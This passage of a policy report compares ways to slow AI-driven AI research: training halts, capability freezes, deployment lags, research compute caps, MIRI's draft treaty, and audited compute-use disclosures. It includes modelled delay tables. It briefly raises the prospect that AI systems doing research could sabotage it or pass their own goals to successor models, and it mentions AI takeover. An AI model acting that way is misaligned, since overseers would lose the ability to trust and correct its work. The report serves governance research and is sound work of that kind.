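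Restarting in steps creates a similar problem. To show that its next model is safe, a developer may have to reveal its planned training methods. Carlsmith thinks a national regulator could keep such secrets, as regulators in other industries do. But an international body would employ people from rival countries, and each government would assume that its country's methods might reach the others' secret projects. AI systems that check a safety case without revealing its contents might help, but Carlsmith regards the problem as a serious barrier to cooperation.

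The temptation to use leaked methods grows over time. Calero says a larger overhang makes exceeding the limit easier and more rewarding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, describes a pause between two sides during which computing keeps growing. The trailing side would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years of compliance. Leaked methods would shorten that time further, leaving inspectors less time to discover a violation and respond.

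## Restrictions aimed at other links in the loop

A training halt stops only the training step of the loop, so unused methods accumulate while it lasts. Other rules would act on different steps by keeping new models out of AI research, limiting the chips that research can use, or forbidding some of the research itself.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

A capability freeze sets a level of ability above which no model may be used for AI research. A deployment lag sets a waiting period before a model may be used for that research. In their 2026 post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project define the lag in two ways. Under the first, a company may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old. Under the second, it may use newer models if they are no more capable than those it had that many months ago.

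Both rules act on the last step of the loop, where a new model joins the research. Under a capability freeze, the company can keep training better models and studying them, but the AIs doing its research stay at the permitted level. Under a training halt, neither the models nor the AIs doing the research improve. Both rules slow research in the same way.

The two rules differ more in what happens to the discoveries. Under a freeze, a new method can go into a model within months, so the company learns whether it works at full scale, and safety staff can examine the result. But the company then has a model that is better than its AI researchers and could put it to work as soon as the freeze ends, or secretly before that. After a halt, the company would first need months to train such a model.

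In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out. The lag would slow progress. It would also delay when the models doing the research become capable enough to sabotage it or to give the next model their own goals.

A rule based on a model's age doesn't restrict the scaffold, so a company could put a nine-month-old model inside a scaffold built this week. A rule based on capability could close that gap if regulators tested the whole agent instead of the model alone.

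On the other hand, an age rule can catch small updates to the weights. In annawang's version, the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights, with an auditor. The developer may then use those weights only for safety testing during a fixed waiting period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Any further training changes the hash, so a model that kept learning from its own work would keep restarting the waiting period. The rule would cover only model families that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident.

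elifland and romeo distinguish a lag on internal use only from a uniform lag, which also delays public release. With an internal-only lag, a company could sell a new model before its own researchers were allowed to use it, and a rival might then use that model for AI research.

### Limiting the chips for research

A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the idea with a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Their proposal would cut the research share to about a fifth and raise the custom
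share to 51%.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

A cap on compute slows the loop but leaves every link in place. Experiments, AI researchers and training runs all get fewer chips, but each discovery still leads to a better model, which is then used in the research. In the growth model, going from 64% to 15% of the same chips makes research about 4.3 times slower, if the pace falls in proportion to labour and experiment compute. The returns to research, r, don't change, so a loop that would have run away at month 15 still runs away, but at month 64.

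That is a delay of four years rather than one. A likely reason for the difference is that the growth model holds the number of chips fixed, while real companies keep buying more. If a company's computing power quadrupled every year, 15% of the new total would equal the original 64% after about a year. A cap set as a percentage would have to keep falling to have a lasting effect.

The AI Futures Project's August proposals included a tighter version. Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to external inference (running models for outside users) and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

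The most restrictive option is a temporary pause in which all compute goes to external inference. The company could not run experiments, train models or use AI systems as researchers. Human staff could still have ideas, but they would have no company chips to test them on. Customers could still use the models for AI research. The rule is relatively simple to enforce because every internal use of a chip is a violation, so auditors don't have to decide what counts as capability research. The AI Futures Project would consider skipping this stopgap if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. Gan's earlier model, in which a pausing company discovers nothing, gives a rough idea of the delay.

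A regulator who mainly wants more safety research could instead take the chips for it from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares this with taking chips from capability research, which gives safety research more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting resources from customers to early safety research lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. This is weaker evidence against caps than it seems, because Gan's regulator also sets a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out the long delay that many supporters of caps want.

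### Caps compared with lags and freezes

In November 2026 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued for blocking internal deployment rather than reallocating compute. According to elifland and romeo, he mostly had in mind a system in which a risk assessment would determine whether a company could use a new model internally.

In their reply, they judge caps to be about as good as lags or freezes as standalone policies, or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows progress immediately while a lag or freeze has long-term and structural benefits. They consider the choice close enough that if one kind of rule is much more feasible, people should push for it.

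The growth model shows why the timing differs. The table gives the software level, which starts at 1, assuming that r is 1.2, T is 3 months, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Under the lag, the AI researchers keep their starting ability for nine months, then improve as the methods did nine months earlier.

| Month | No rule | Nine-month lag | 15% cap | Capability freeze |
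|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 244 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 18 | runaway growth since month 15 | 22 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 27 | – | 102 | 27 | 16 |
| 36 | – | about 580 | 143 | 22 |

The cap holds progress back most in the first year and a half. By month 27 the freeze holds it back more, because researchers under the freeze never improve, while the capped company's do. The lag acts like a freeze at first, but then the loop reconnects and progress accelerates again. Under the lag, the software level rises 4.2-fold in the second nine months, 4.7-fold in the third and 5.6-fold in the fourth.

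These figures overstate the cap's effect because they hold the number of chips fixed. They also slightly understate the lag's effect, because a real nine-month rule would send researchers back to an older model on the first day. People still direct most AI research today, so a rule that restricts only AI systems doing research would have less effect now than it does in the table.

### Letting risk decide

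Any of these restrictions can apply all the time or only when some condition isn't met. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that its best guess at the ideal system was a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors. For example, a company might have to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. This would give the company a reason to choose a less efficient but safer training method, and it could move ahead whenever it had a strong argument that the next step was safe.

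In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, posted on the group's blog by the end of November, Westover (2026) objects to letting a company deploy a model once it has convinced auditors that the model is safe. If the company has poor security, thieves can take its new methods even if it never deploys anything dangerous. Blocking only the dangerous deployments may also mean slowing down too late. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects confused judgements, made under heavy pressure to let development continue, after which companies would carry on much as before with official approval.

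The objection about theft also applies to lags and freezes, since both let companies keep building better models. It applies less to a cap, which slows the discovery of methods worth stealing.

Amodei takes nearly the opposite view. Lifland reports that he favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching progress in safety and security, and sees less promise in compute caps. He also points out that AI companies have used AI in their research for years, for instance to speed up the mathematics on their chips or to write code that filters data. His proposed waiting period is meant to draw a principled line somewhere between such uses and models that would build their successors with no human involvement or understanding.

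He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so domestic rules alone probably can't achieve it. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

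### Restricting the research itself

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have a coalition led by the United States and China enforce its limits.

- The agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations. Some near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly over this line, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24.
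- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Post-training may not exceed 10^23 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).
- Any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to move into a monitored facility.

The restricted research includes more efficient AI chips and training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop. It also includes ways to spread training over many sites, which would make violations harder to detect. Some of this research would be illegal and some would need supervision. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

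Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better algorithms would weaken the compute limits until inspectors had to monitor home computers. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the required compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual pace. An approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that limits on training runs would hardly matter.

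This agreement restricts several links in the loop, but it lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues want it in force before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development. They write that once such an AI exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. That condition is getting harder to meet, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development in August. It is also unclear whether the draft would restrict a better scaffold around an existing model, because the examples in MIRI's summary are about training methods and chips.

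The agreement has no modelled delay. Its drafters want it to last until the main dangers are under control, potentially for decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would forbid people to share prohibited research. Because publication gives everyone the better methods, Plan A depends more heavily on control over the chips.

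Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend Plan A but don't predict that it will happen. In their scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This ten-year delay is based on the whole plan working, so it isn't comparable with the modelled effect of a single rule.

### The trouble with defining research

Inspectors can detect a frontier training run from the chips it uses, but eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the past innovations Barnett studied. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so inspectors who watched only the chips would miss much forbidden research.

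Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring people as well, through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence that somebody had done the forbidden research. The checks would also reduce the reward for secret work, because nobody could openly train with the results.

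Compute caps also depend on a definition, and Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define precisely. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This prevents companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work, but safety staff would have to compete with everyone else for the capped 15% whenever their work had some capability benefit.

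A lag hinders safety work less if staff can test the new model during the wait. But safety work also includes designing new safeguards, and unless the rule exempts all safety research, staff would have to use an older model as an assistant for that.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody knows what "pacing" AI means or how it would work in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't follow. He thinks a pause would likely be a blunder if development later resumed from a worse position. Yet he expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, and warns that they will choose a flawed one if nobody has worked out a better mechanism.

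### Why inspectors need to know what the chips are doing

A company could evade any of these rules by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every proposal short of switching off the chips therefore requires companies to report regularly how they use their computing, and outside auditors to check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others.

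A compute cap clearly requires auditing, but so does a lag. Auditors have to check that no internal job uses a model still in its waiting period. They also have to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs, because the company could offer the new model as a product, use that product for AI research, and quietly bring the results back. The company could also get around the lag by renting a competitor's newer model. For a training halt, auditors have to check that no unmonitored data centre is doing a banned training run.

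Lifland adds that regulators would still want such reports even if they could verify a training delay without them, because slowing the build-up of unused methods requires tracking the computing used for research.

Larsen and Dean describe how the reports could work. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, what type of chip it used, how long it ran, and which data or model it involved. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company publishes the totals, and a third-party auditor verifies them.

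The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They believe further measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could really be using 21%.

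The loopholes that worry them most include computing outside the company and capability research that the company has misclassified. Both can occur without any intent to deceive, since a team under pressure may sincerely describe its work as safety research.

The last table compares the rules. Figures from the growth model use the same assumptions as before and show the delay in reaching a software level of 22, which takes researchers about six months with no rule.

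| Rule | Link it cuts | Feedback that remains | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all frontier training | From discoveries to new weights | Better scaffolds, cheaper inference, smaller permitted runs | 30 months in the growth model, or about 8 if the ban ends after a year |
| Capability freeze | From new models to AI research | Cheaper inference, and better scaffolds unless the test covers the whole agent | 30 months in the growth model |
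| Lag of 60–90 days | The same link, temporarily | The whole loop, with a short delay | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher and 3.5–5 to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) |
| Lag of nine months | The same link, temporarily | The whole loop, with a longer delay | 12 months in the growth model |
| Research compute cap of 15% | None, but every link slows | The whole loop | One year to the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean); 20 months in the growth model |
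| All compute on external inference | Experiments, training and in-house AI research | AI research that customers do with the models | For a 12-month pause, 12 months to the next milestone and about 5 to the last (Gan) |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Restricted research and large training runs | Use of existing models, and hidden research on small clusters | No figure; potentially decades by design |
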